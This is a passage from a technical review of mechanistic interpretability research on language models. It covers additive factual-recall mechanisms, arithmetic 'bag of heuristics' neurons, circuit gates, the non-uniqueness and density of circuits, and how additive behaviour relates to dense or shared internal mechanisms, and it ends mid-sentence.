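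They measured each component's direct contribution to the logits by applying the model's final linear map to that component's output alone. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, so they could also split its contribution between the subject tokens and the relation tokens. They found four mechanisms:

- Subject heads read mainly the subject and promote facts about it, whatever the question. One still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.
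- Relation heads read mainly the relation and promote many answers of the right kind, such as countries, without favouring the correct one.
- Mixed heads read both and do both jobs.
- MLP layers at the last token also promote many answers of the right kind.

For the Colosseum, the subject supports "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation supports "Italy" and "Spain". Only "Italy" gets support from both. Among the answers the researchers checked, "Albania" and "Rome" ranked highest after "Italy", which fits this account.

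Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern the additive motif. Several components with different outputs each raise the logit of the correct answer, and together they select it even when one alone would not. On average, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These percentages exclude several components that lowered the logit.

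The averages hide large differences between relations. The researchers removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits and measured how much the loss increased:

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

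The loss on the country questions was 0.51 before any removal, so a 710% increase lowers the typical probability of the correct answer from about 60% to under 2%.

### Whether recall is additive in the prompt

If subject heads depended only on the subject, and relation heads and MLP layers only on the relation, these mechanisms together would give

logit(answer) = g(subject, answer) + h(relation, answer)

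This is a sum of two main effects. If each possible answer gets one point for being a fact about the subject and one for being of the right kind, the correct answer gets two points and every other answer gets at most one. Additive logits are therefore enough to answer these factual questions, but not the calendar questions.

The formula fails when one subject has two answers of the same kind. Suppose one person was born in France and died in Italy, while another was born in Italy and died in France. Changing either the person or the relation reverses the correct answer, which is the XOR pattern again. The ten relations Chughtai and colleagues used don't include such conflicts, so their results can't show how a model handles them.

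Some of their experiments do support separate effects. They swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between sports prompts with different subjects, and average performance hardly changed. If those heads had carried information about the athlete, the swap should have lowered performance.

But the separation is incomplete. A few subject heads attend more to the subject when the prompt asks for the kind of fact they supply. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, one head attended only to the relation tokens but still promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the correct sport. Earlier layers had copied information about the athlete onto the relation tokens, so the contribution that seemed to come from the relation depended on both the subject and the relation.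 Splitting a head's output by token position therefore doesn't fully separate the effects of the prompt's features.

The percentages for the four mechanisms also aren't additive shares, because they measure the average size of a logit, not its variance across prompts. A direct test would run every subject with every relation and apply functional ANOVA to the logits.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate their motif with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the log-odds of "true" for multiples of 2, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The circuits' outputs add, but if the prompt features are the number's digits, the second circuit's output depends on all the digits jointly.

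### Later work on recall

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that later components partly undo or strengthen what earlier ones write. In GPT-2 small, they approximated the output of an MLP as a weighted sum of the outputs of the attention heads in the same layer, the incoming residual stream and a constant vector. The weight was 0.08 for a head that copies the country's name to the end of a prompt about capitals and −0.64 for another head, so the MLP slightly amplified the first and cancelled most of the second.

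The final layer lowered the probability of the correct capital. Counteracting this effect raised the probability from 5.5% to 25.9%. An explanation that includes only the components favouring an answer therefore leaves out part of the computation.

An MLP can respond to attention heads without creating interactions. When Lv and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs with weighted sums of the heads' outputs, the model's predictions changed little. A sum with fixed weights passes on main effects and adds no interactions. But all the prompts asked for capitals, so the test can't show whether the MLPs combine a country with a relation.

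Facts that change over time more clearly require a joint effect. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid but becomes Juventus if the year is changed to 2020. They studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions that each model answered correctly for at least two different years whose answers differ.

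The year influences the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, information about the year moves to the subject's tokens. From the middle layers onwards, it also moves directly to the last token, and later MLP layers use it to favour the right answer. To test the first route, Niwa and colleagues took the activation at the subject's last token from one year's prompt and inserted it into another year's prompt. This raised the logit of the first year's answer and lowered that of the second, while the logits of the subject's answers for other years hardly changed.

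Most of the year's effect was specific to the combination of subject and year. Niwa and colleagues used other subjects to estimate a single vector that the year might add to every subject, but it recovered at most about a quarter of the effect. The contributions of the two routes still added up, so a model can be close to additive over internal routes while a subject and a year interact strongly within one of them.

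Niwa and colleagues also found that which heads read the subject depended far more on the relation than on the year. Chughtai and colleagues had found only a few heads whose attention depended on the relation in an interpretable way, and considered this mechanism relatively unimportant. The results may differ because Niwa and colleagues used larger models, or because they put five worked examples before each question.

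### Arithmetic with many simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that many weak contributions also select the answer to prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. The output of each MLP layer is itself a sum over neurons:

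MLP output = Σ (activation of neuron n) × (output vector of neuron n)

Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each of the four basic arithmetic operations, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to the remainder after division, a pattern of digits or the size of one of the two numbers. An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons selected for each operation to at least one such pattern. The researchers call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

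For example, suppose that three groups of neurons each add one point to the answers that fit their rule:

- The result is between 150 and 180.
- The result ends in 8.
- The result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

Many numbers satisfy each rule, but only 158 gets all three points. The model can select the answer by adding the points, without any single neuron calculating it.

To test whether the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it generally fell less on other prompts. The remaining rules presumably kept many answers correct. Disabling neurons from several rules that fit the same prompt reduced accuracy further. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero.

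The circuit as a whole, including its attention heads, scored 0.96 for faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Each term is the correct answer's logit divided by the largest logit, and ablation replaces activations with their averages. The score doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of answers right. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has the largest logit, 20, the ratio is 0.95, although the model would give the wrong answer.

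The rules add up over neurons, but many are far from additive over the two numbers in the prompt. Take the neuron for results between 150 and 180:

| | subtract 68 | subtract 168 |
|---|---|---|
| start from 226 | 158, active | 58, inactive |
| start from 326 | 258, inactive | 158, active |

If the neuron is fully active or inactive, its main effects over these four prompts are zero and all its variance comes from the interaction. Other neurons in the circuit respond to only one of the numbers, and later layers often use this information.

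Later studies confirmed that the neurons matter but questioned whether they amount to an unordered bag of rules. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared arithmetic problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. The most important neurons overlapped across the formats, most strongly among the top 50 to 100 per layer. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction. This shows that the shared neurons can produce the answer in any of the formats, but it is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because the copied activations already contain information about the correct answer.

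Based on a small qualitative study of neurons in Llama 3 8B, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that the heuristic neurons may be parts of circuits that handle units, tens and hundreds separately. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that do much of the adding in Llama-3.1-8B, which also suggests a more organised process. Both accounts may be partly right. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model, and that its own methods cannot rule out exact computation.

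### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Components' direct contributions to the logits always sum, but the effects of removing components need not, because later components respond to the change. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies these joint effects as gates. If components A₁ and A₂ both send information to component B, an AND gate needs both inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them.

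There are two common ways to test whether an input matters. Noising starts with a normal run of the model and replaces one activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, which differs in some detail that changes the answer. Denoising starts with the corrupted prompt and restores one normal activation. Chen and colleagues built a small network in which the inputs are 1 and 1 for the AND and OR gates, and 1 and 1.5 for the ADDER. Changing one input has these effects on B:

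| Gate | Remove one input from the full model | Restore one input to the corrupted model |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 → 1.5 or 1 | 0 → 1 or 1.5 |

Noising therefore reveals AND gates but can miss OR gates, because an OR gate's other input keeps B active. Denoising reveals OR gates but can miss AND gates, because restoring one input is not enough to activate B. Both reveal ADDER gates. Most methods for finding circuits use only noising. Some find just one input of an OR gate, and which one they find depends on the order of the search or its starting values. This is one reason different searches can return different circuits for the same task.

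The two tests together measure an interaction. Write B(1,0) for the output when only A₁ has its normal value. Then

(effect of removing A₂) − (effect of restoring A₂) = B(1,1) − B(1,0) − B(0,1) + B(0,0)

The right side is the Möbius coefficient for the pair. It is +1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate and 0 for the ADDER. Real components can fall anywhere in between, so the three labels divide a continuous scale.

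Chen and colleagues ran both noising and denoising searches on GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one.

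These results support the labels on average, but an ADDER label doesn't guarantee additivity. An XOR gate would get the same label, because changing either input reverses its output in both tests. Removing both inputs would reveal the XOR gate, because its output would return to its original value.

The proportion of each gate depended heavily on the search method:

- ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, found nearly equal numbers of all three.
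- EAP, which estimates effects from gradients, found far fewer OR connections.
- EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep, found few AND or OR connections, so most were ADDER.

These figures depend as much on the methods as on GPT-2. Chen and colleagues also aimed to give the noising and denoising circuits the same number of connections. If the numbers match exactly, there must be as many AND as OR connections, whatever the model does.

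ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output with all three methods, while AND and OR gates had smaller effects that were similar to each other. This supports the view that summation accounts for much of the model's behaviour, but the evidence covers only three simple tasks in a small, old model.

The types of gate also differed in which components they combined. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". AND gates usually joined heads with different functions, such as one that detects a repeated name and one that tracks the previous word. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, which may serve as backups for one another. ADDER gates tended to combine components from early and late layers.

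### Removing attention heads

Butler and colleagues measured interactions between attention heads in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They applied ProxySPEX, their method that uses boosted trees to find interactions, to heads instead of words. They used 120 of 231 multiple-choice questions on US history to choose heads and the rest for testing.

The researchers studied three groups of layers, each with 96 heads: the first three layers, three in the middle and the last three. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random subsets of heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and fitted both ProxySPEX and an additive LASSO surrogate to the results. They then used each surrogate to choose which heads to keep.

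At every pruning level tested, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than those chosen by LASSO, so modelling interactions made it possible to remove more heads for the same accuracy. ProxySPEX also beat the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. The test set has only 111 questions, so each question changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and small differences mean little, but the advantage was consistent.

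An additive surrogate gives separate scores to two heads that can replace each other, and these scores don't show that keeping either one may be enough. Choosing heads by these scores could therefore keep both or remove both, which is a practical reason to model interactions.

Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variance in the deeper layers. Heads in the same layer can't receive each other's outputs, so their interactions must arise later, possibly in the MLP layers that follow.

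Two aspects of the experiment could also produce these interactions. First, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads in each layer to compensate for the removed ones. If 8 of the 32 heads remain, each counts four times as much, so a head's effect depends on how many others in its layer are present. With random subsets that keep about half the heads, the scaling factor typically varies by around 18%. The scaling worked the same way at every depth, so on its own it doesn't explain why interactions increased in deeper layers.

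Second, accuracy changes only when the model switches to a different answer, so heads can appear to interact even if their effects on the log-odds are exactly additive. This matters most in the last layers, where little of the network remains to combine the heads' outputs. Repeating the experiment with log-odds instead of accuracy would show how much of the interaction comes from the network itself.

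## One task, many circuits: how concentrated the computation is

A task has a circuit if its computation is concentrated in a small part of the network and the rest hardly matters. Researchers have tested this idea most often on indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as the earlier one about Mary, John and the drink. The right next word is the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

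*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. Name-mover heads, for example, promote the right name, and heads of another class suppress the wrong one. The paper's tests supported this account but also pointed to gaps in it. Later researchers often write about "the" circuit for this task, as if there were only one.

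### Finding and scoring a circuit

Automated searches usually work on edges, each of which carries the output of one component to a later one. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges if each head's separate inputs all count. A search decides which edges to keep, and researchers then score the result in three ways:

- Sufficiency is the accuracy when only the circuit's edges work normally.
- Necessity is the damage from removing the circuit and keeping everything else.
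- Minimality is the fraction of all edges that the circuit contains.

Removing an edge means replacing the value it carries, and the choice of replacement affects the size of the circuit. The replacement can be zero or, as in noising, the value from a corrupted prompt, which preserves whatever the two prompts have in common. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues ran the ACDC search with each replacement on the indirect object task, using the same threshold for keeping an edge. The search kept an average of 353 edges with values from corrupted prompts and 2,195 with zeros.

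Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that many studies test a circuit by keeping every edge that leaves a selected component, not just the edges that the search selected. Keeping the extra edges raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

### Two subgraphs that share 4% of their edges

Chen and colleagues looked for a second circuit for the same task. Their search gives every edge an on–off switch and trains the switches towards three goals: the edges left on should do the task, there should be few of them, and the rest of the network should fail without them. Edges that are switched off carry zeros, so each circuit has to do the task by itself. In the second search, they added a penalty for using any edge from the first circuit.

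An answer counts as correct if the right name is more probable than the other name, so guessing scores 50%. Chen and colleagues used only prompts that the full model gets right.

| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 (3.56%) | 1,289 (3.97%) |
| Accuracy of the subgraph alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The subgraphs share 96 edges, 4.1% of their combined 2,351. This overlap is very small, but it is about twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Similar pairs for eight other tasks overlapped by 5% to 11%. The penalty accounts for part of the low overlap. Without it, the subgraphs from two searches that differed only in their random starting values overlapped by 18.5% on the indirect object task.

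The subgraphs differ more in their connections than in their components. They share 64% of their combined components, but random selection would give an overlap of about 54%, because each subgraph uses about 70% of all components.

In the last row of the table, the model without A still contains 93% of B's edges, yet it does no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both subgraphs, or the other 30,000 or so edges interfere with B once A is gone. Chen and colleagues argue that both subgraphs are already active when the model runs normally. But if B were an independent mechanism, it should have kept working after A was removed.

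### A core of eleven edges, and then three

Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times. The subgraphs averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they covered 7,382 edges, but only 11 of those (0.15%) appeared in all 20 subgraphs.

The 20 subgraphs look more like 20 ways of adding to one small core than 20 separate mechanisms, because the 11 edges they all share score over 90% on their own. Chen and colleagues conclude instead that the searches do not converge on a common core. But the percentage of shared edges can only fall as more subgraphs are compared, and 20 random subgraphs of this size would cover about 14,300 edges and almost certainly have none in common.

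Within those 11 edges, three form a single path that scores 86.7% alone. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to a head in one of the last layers, and from there to the output. Chen and colleagues removed these edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

As Chen and colleagues emphasise, the model can still do the task after losing any single edge, but it fails when any two are removed. An accuracy of 31% is worse than guessing, so the damaged model usually prefers the wrong name. The figures also suggest that the edges interact. If each edge added a fixed amount to the log-odds of the right name, removing the third should lower accuracy further, but it hardly does.

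When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using these three edges, it found no subgraph with more than 80% accuracy. They then split the task by the order of the two names in the first clause and searched for each order separately. The search found accurate subgraphs without the core, each with under 3.5% of the edges. So whether the core is essential depends on what counts as one task.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on an equal mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, but a circuit found on either task alone was not.

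### Why many sets of edges can give the same total

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the variety of circuits. As an illustration, suppose that each of 20 edges adds between 0 and 1 to the log-odds of the right answer, and that a circuit keeps ten of them. There are 184,756 possible circuits, each with a total between 0 and 10. If we divide that range into 1,000 intervals of width 0.01, at least one interval must contain the totals of 185 or more circuits, which are therefore within 0.01 of one another.

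The full argument has four steps:

1. Approximate a circuit's logits as a constant plus one contribution from each edge it keeps.
2. Count the possible circuits of a given size. If they outnumber the intervals, two of them must have nearly equal totals.
3. If one interval contains enough circuits, they can't all overlap heavily, so at least two of them share few edges.
4. Suppose the full model prefers its answer by a margin γ. A circuit whose logits all differ from the full model's by less than γ/2 must give the same answer.

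The proof leaves out normalisation layers and relies on two stronger assumptions. The first is that contributions add up, at least approximately, for every circuit considered. This is a linear approximation around the full model, which works best for small changes, but the circuits in the experiments remove about 97% of the edges. The results for the three-edge core also suggest that contributions don't simply add.

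The second is that each circuit's logits are close to the full model's. Counting shows only that two circuits agree, possibly on a wrong answer. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect that small accurate circuits may not be unique where they exist, but it doesn't establish that they exist.

The counting argument also becomes much weaker with more prompts, because the two circuits have to match on all of them. In the example with 20 edges, two prompts give a million combinations of intervals, which is more than the number of possible circuits, so two circuits are no longer guaranteed to match.

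For circuits of 1,000 edges in a graph of 32,500, the theorem guarantees an overlap below 4% only if there are fewer than about 10¹³ combinations. If a single edge can shift the log-odds by as much as the tolerated difference, each prompt needs about 2,000 intervals, so the guarantee covers only a handful of prompts. Matching circuits may well exist for more prompts, because real totals cluster in the middle of the range, but the evidence for them comes from the searches, not the theorem.

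Requiring a circuit to match more outputs has the same effect as adding more prompts. A circuit for the indirect object task only has to compare two names correctly, whereas GPT-2 assigns probabilities to about 50,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues tested this difference with the Edge Pruning search. When they trained it only to give the right answer, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6%. Training it to match the model's full probability distribution raised the lowest overlap to 34% and the average circuit size from 320 to 499 edges.

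### How much of the graph a prediction needs

In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) used the full distribution as their standard. They studied 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 Wikipedia fragments of about 20 words each. Their graph is finer than that of Chen and colleagues, with a separate edge for each attention head and each pair of tokens it connects.

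For every prediction, they worked backwards from the output, kept the edges that carry large vectors and set the others to zero. They measured the error by total variation distance:

error = ½ Σ |P(full model) − P(subgraph)|, summed over all tokens

This is the amount of probability that the subgraph puts on the wrong tokens. It ranges from 0 to 1.

On average, the error fell roughly in a straight line as the subgraph grew, with no threshold size at which a small subgraph became good enough. Kervadec and colleagues define computation density as the area under the curve of error against subgraph size. A straight line from 1 to 0 would give a density of 0.5, and a prediction that needed only a few edges would have a density near 0.

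Most densities were in the middle of the range, but they varied considerably with the input. For OLMo2-7B, a fragment about a music review had a density of 0.5, and one about the history of mathematics in social analysis had a density of 0.8. Inputs that were dense for one model tended to be dense for the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. Computation was denser for rarer words. Density fell as the context grew longer in three of the five models tested for this.

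Matching the full model's most likely token is much easier than matching its whole distribution. Suppose the full model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and a subgraph gives them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The subgraph has the right top token, but its error is 0.5. Kervadec and colleagues note that heavy pruning often preserves the top token but flattens the rest of the distribution.

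In OLMo2-7B, subgraphs with 30% of the edges were enough to recover the top token. That 30% was the average size at one of 15 thresholds, so it isn't a minimum. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, by the same group, gives a figure of only about a thousandth. These results are therefore compatible with the small subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found for a task that only required choosing between two names.

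Ranking edges by size is a weakness of the method. A large vector may point in a direction that hardly affects the output, or another component may cancel it, while a small vector may determine the answer. The straight line therefore shows how many edges are enough under this ranking, and a better ranking might need far fewer. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge this, though they did check that their subgraphs beat random ones of the same size. They also warn that setting edges to zero can put a network into states it never normally enters. ACDC kept six times as many edges when it replaced the removed ones with zeros as when it used values from corrupted prompts, so this choice could have a large effect on density.

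### Signals that are active on most text

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives an example of large vectors that have little direct effect on the next token. "Dense" in the title describes sparse-autoencoder directions that are active on many inputs, not computations that need many components.

Some of these directions in Gemma 2 2B lie in a part of the residual stream that accounts for much of its length but has almost no direct effect on the logits. Removing one pair of them still made the model's predictions more confident. The effect shrank when the researchers held the normalisation layer's scale fixed, so the pair seems to work mainly by changing that scale. Rescaling the final state changes how confident the model is but not which token it ranks as most likely. A circuit could therefore omit such a signal if it is scored only on its top answer, but not if it is scored on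 the whole distribution.

Other directions of this kind track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, its part of speech, or the first letter of the words the model is about to predict. They don't seem to be artefacts of training the autoencoder, because far fewer appeared when the researchers removed the space these directions span and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. Removing the same number of less active directions did not have this effect.

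Searches that compare a prompt with a corrupted version would tend to miss signals like position, because these are often the same in both. A small circuit found this way explains why the model chose one name over the other, but it leaves out some of what the model needs to produce a name at all.

### Different edges, same computation

Circuits with different edges can compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, and has to answer D. They made prompts with words from four frequency bands, from very common to rarer, plus a mixed control, and searched for a circuit in each of these five conditions. With three repeats in each of five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

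The circuits were less specialised than they looked. Two circuits from the same band shared 39% to 79% of their combined edges, depending on the model, and circuits from different bands shared slightly less. When Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found in only one band's circuit and added them to the edges common to all five conditions, the gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. Only 1–2% of these single-band edges turned up in every repeat of the search, so most seem to have been found by chance.

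In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict, because those edges alone recovered between 14% and 71%, with the lowest figure in the largest model. A shrinking intersection, like the one Chen and colleagues report, is therefore compatible with a large amount of shared computation.

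The tests could also detect a real difference. When Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, the same procedure showed that the two circuits behaved differently. Their main result is good evidence that differences in edges alone don't establish different mechanisms. It doesn't directly refute Chen and colleagues, because it covers simple tasks in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the search didn't penalize circuits for being similar.

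### Components, neurons and internal features

How concentrated a computation looks also depends on the units of the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) with circuits made of single MLP neurons. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest estimated effect. The task's circuit was the set of units kept for at least half the prompts.

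They asked whether the same units recur across prompts (consistency) and whether removing a task's circuit hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does (specificity). The figures below come from EAP-IG, a variant of EAP.

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical prompt's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

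Component circuits are consistent but carry little information about any particular task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Removing a whole MLP layer probably disrupts almost anything the model does.

Neuron circuits are specific but vary from prompt to prompt. The models have between about 230,000 and 350,000 neurons, so 10% is at least 23,000 per prompt. About a thousand of these recur in at least half the prompts, and removing them still substantially damaged performance on most tasks. This suggests that a fairly small set of neurons matters across a task, while a much larger set changes with the prompt. On the indirect object task, however, removing the neuron circuit did not lower accuracy.

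In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, although a sparse autoencoder might be expected to give circuits that are both consistent and specific. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be sparse in ordinary neurons, without a learned dictionary, and Li and Subramani drew on its findings when they chose neurons as their units.

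The circuits also depended on the search method. Two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. A unit's presence in a published circuit may therefore depend as much on the method as on the task.

### A network built to be sparse

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer network on short children's stories. Its computation has to be concentrated because only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can affect the output for any token.

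The network predicts "eat" with 98% probability after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". It kept 95% of that probability with only 11 neurons left on, and 20% with those 11 switched off and the rest on. The 11 include neurons that respond to hunger and others that promote verbs. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the original probability, and the median was 12.

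These counts cover only MLP neurons, and the attention heads all stay on. Each circuit also explains only one prediction, so a circuit for a whole task could be much larger, as Li and Subramani's results suggest. The network shows that a model can predict simple text using very few neurons at a time, but its design forces it to, so it isn't evidence that GPT-2 or Llama works the same way.

This sparsity required moderately wider MLP layers. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions with different widths and numbers of active neurons. From the trend, they estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight per layer requires MLP layers about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well.

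## What additive behaviour would imply for circuits and for dense accounts

Before arguing from a model's behaviour to its mechanism, it helps to place the four main kinds of prompt by order and spread.

| Prompts | Order | Spread over the prompt | Main doubt about the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details | Low | Many terms | A few metadata fields can dominate |
| Sentence removal | Low | Few terms | Sentences that repeat or complete each other interact |
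| Word masking | Mixed | Few terms | Much of the variance in question answering remains unexplained |
| Calendar questions | High | One three-way term, for an ideal answer | Arora and colleagues split the activations, not the output |

The "low order" label is least certain for sentence removal, because ContextCite's score measures only the ranking of deletions, and Kang and colleagues found that single sentences often explained less than half the variance (R²) on Hotpot QA. The label therefore suits questions that one or two sentences can answer, but not questions about documents in general.

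No row combines high order with many terms. Models may rarely behave that way, but current methods would also have trouble detecting it, because full enumeration works only for short lists and SPEX assumes that few coefficients are large. Some of the unexplained variance in question answering could come from such behaviour.

### From additive behaviour to a dense mechanism

The case for a dense account is strongest for irrelevant details. Suppose a model starts with log-odds of −4 for "yes", and rewording each of 20 sentences adds 0.4. Together, the rewordings raise the log-odds to +4 and the probability from 2% to 98%. Any three rewordings account for only 1.2 of the 8 units, and on their own would raise the probability to only 6%.

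When the effects of sentences add, no small group has more effect than the sum of its members' effects, so a list of three sentences leaves out 85% of the cause. A short list could explain the whole change if the sentences interacted instead, for example if two of them formed an AND gate.

The same problem could arise inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues simplify their maps of influence between internal features by removing nodes and edges that contribute little. If the model kept 20 small effects separate, this step could remove most of what produced the answer.

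Several researchers defend parts of this argument. Boix-Adsera and Tessler call their finding a hurdle for interpretability for much the same reason. Kervadec and colleagues argue that their density results call into question the sparsity assumption behind much circuit research. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues favour "a more distributed view", in which competing and partly redundant mechanisms produce the behaviour. But neither Kervadec's group nor Chen's measures additivity over the prompt, and Boix-Adsera and Tessler offer no mechanism. The step from additive behaviour to a dense mechanism is therefore an inference, not a finding of any of these papers.

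The inference also relies more on spread than on additivity, since an output that depends on a single word is perfectly additive too.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

Even if many features of the prompt affect the output, that doesn't establish that the mechanism is dense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "underspecification" for the general problem that several distinct explanations can fit the same inputs and outputs equally well. Two invented networks illustrate this problem. Both take ten prompt features, x₁ to x₁₀, each +1 or −1.

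Shared network: t = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀, then log-odds = 0.4t

Separate network: uᵢ = xᵢ for each feature, then log-odds = 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + … + 0.4u₁₀

The shared network adds up the features early and stores the total along one internal direction, while the separate network keeps each feature in its own direction until the last layer. Both give the same log-odds for all 1,024 prompts, so no experiment that changes only the prompt can distinguish them. Their main effects, additive share (100%) and spread over the prompt are all the same.

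Interventions on the activations can. Take the prompt in which every feature is +1, so that both networks start at 4.0:

| Change | Shared network | Separate network |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse one feature in the prompt | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Set one internal direction to its average over all prompts | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Copy one internal direction from the prompt with every feature at −1 | −4.0 | 3.2 |
| Remove the direction found by varying features 1 to 5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

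For the last test, an experimenter reverses the first five features together, records the direction in which the activation moves, and sets the activation along that direction to its average. In the shared network, this also removes the contribution of the other five features, because they use the same direction. In the separate network, those five still contribute 2.0.

The last test is the most useful in a real model because it doesn't require knowing the right directions in advance. Finding one direction that controls the answer would be weaker evidence, because the separate network has one too: the direction in which all ten features increase together controls the log-odds completely. Every model also has such a direction just before the output, because the log-odds is a linear function of the final state, apart from rescaling.

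Steering experiments have the same limitation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction changes the log-odds of persona-matching behaviour roughly in proportion to the push. Both invented networks would respond this way, so the result doesn't show that a model normally collects evidence along that direction. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) likewise treats the choice of directions as an experimental hypothesis that doesn't by itself show how the network organises its computation.

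Real models contain something like both networks. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "harmful request" features that collect input from features for many kinds of harmful content, much as the shared network collects its total. They also found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied.

A researcher might also want to compare two models without first finding out how either works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm for estimating whether two models share a mechanistic interpretation, and demonstrates it on toy and pretrained language models.

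### Clues in the small interactions

If additivity is slightly imperfect, behaviour alone can provide a clue. Suppose that feature i adds bᵢxᵢ to the shared total, and that the later layer responds with a slight curve:

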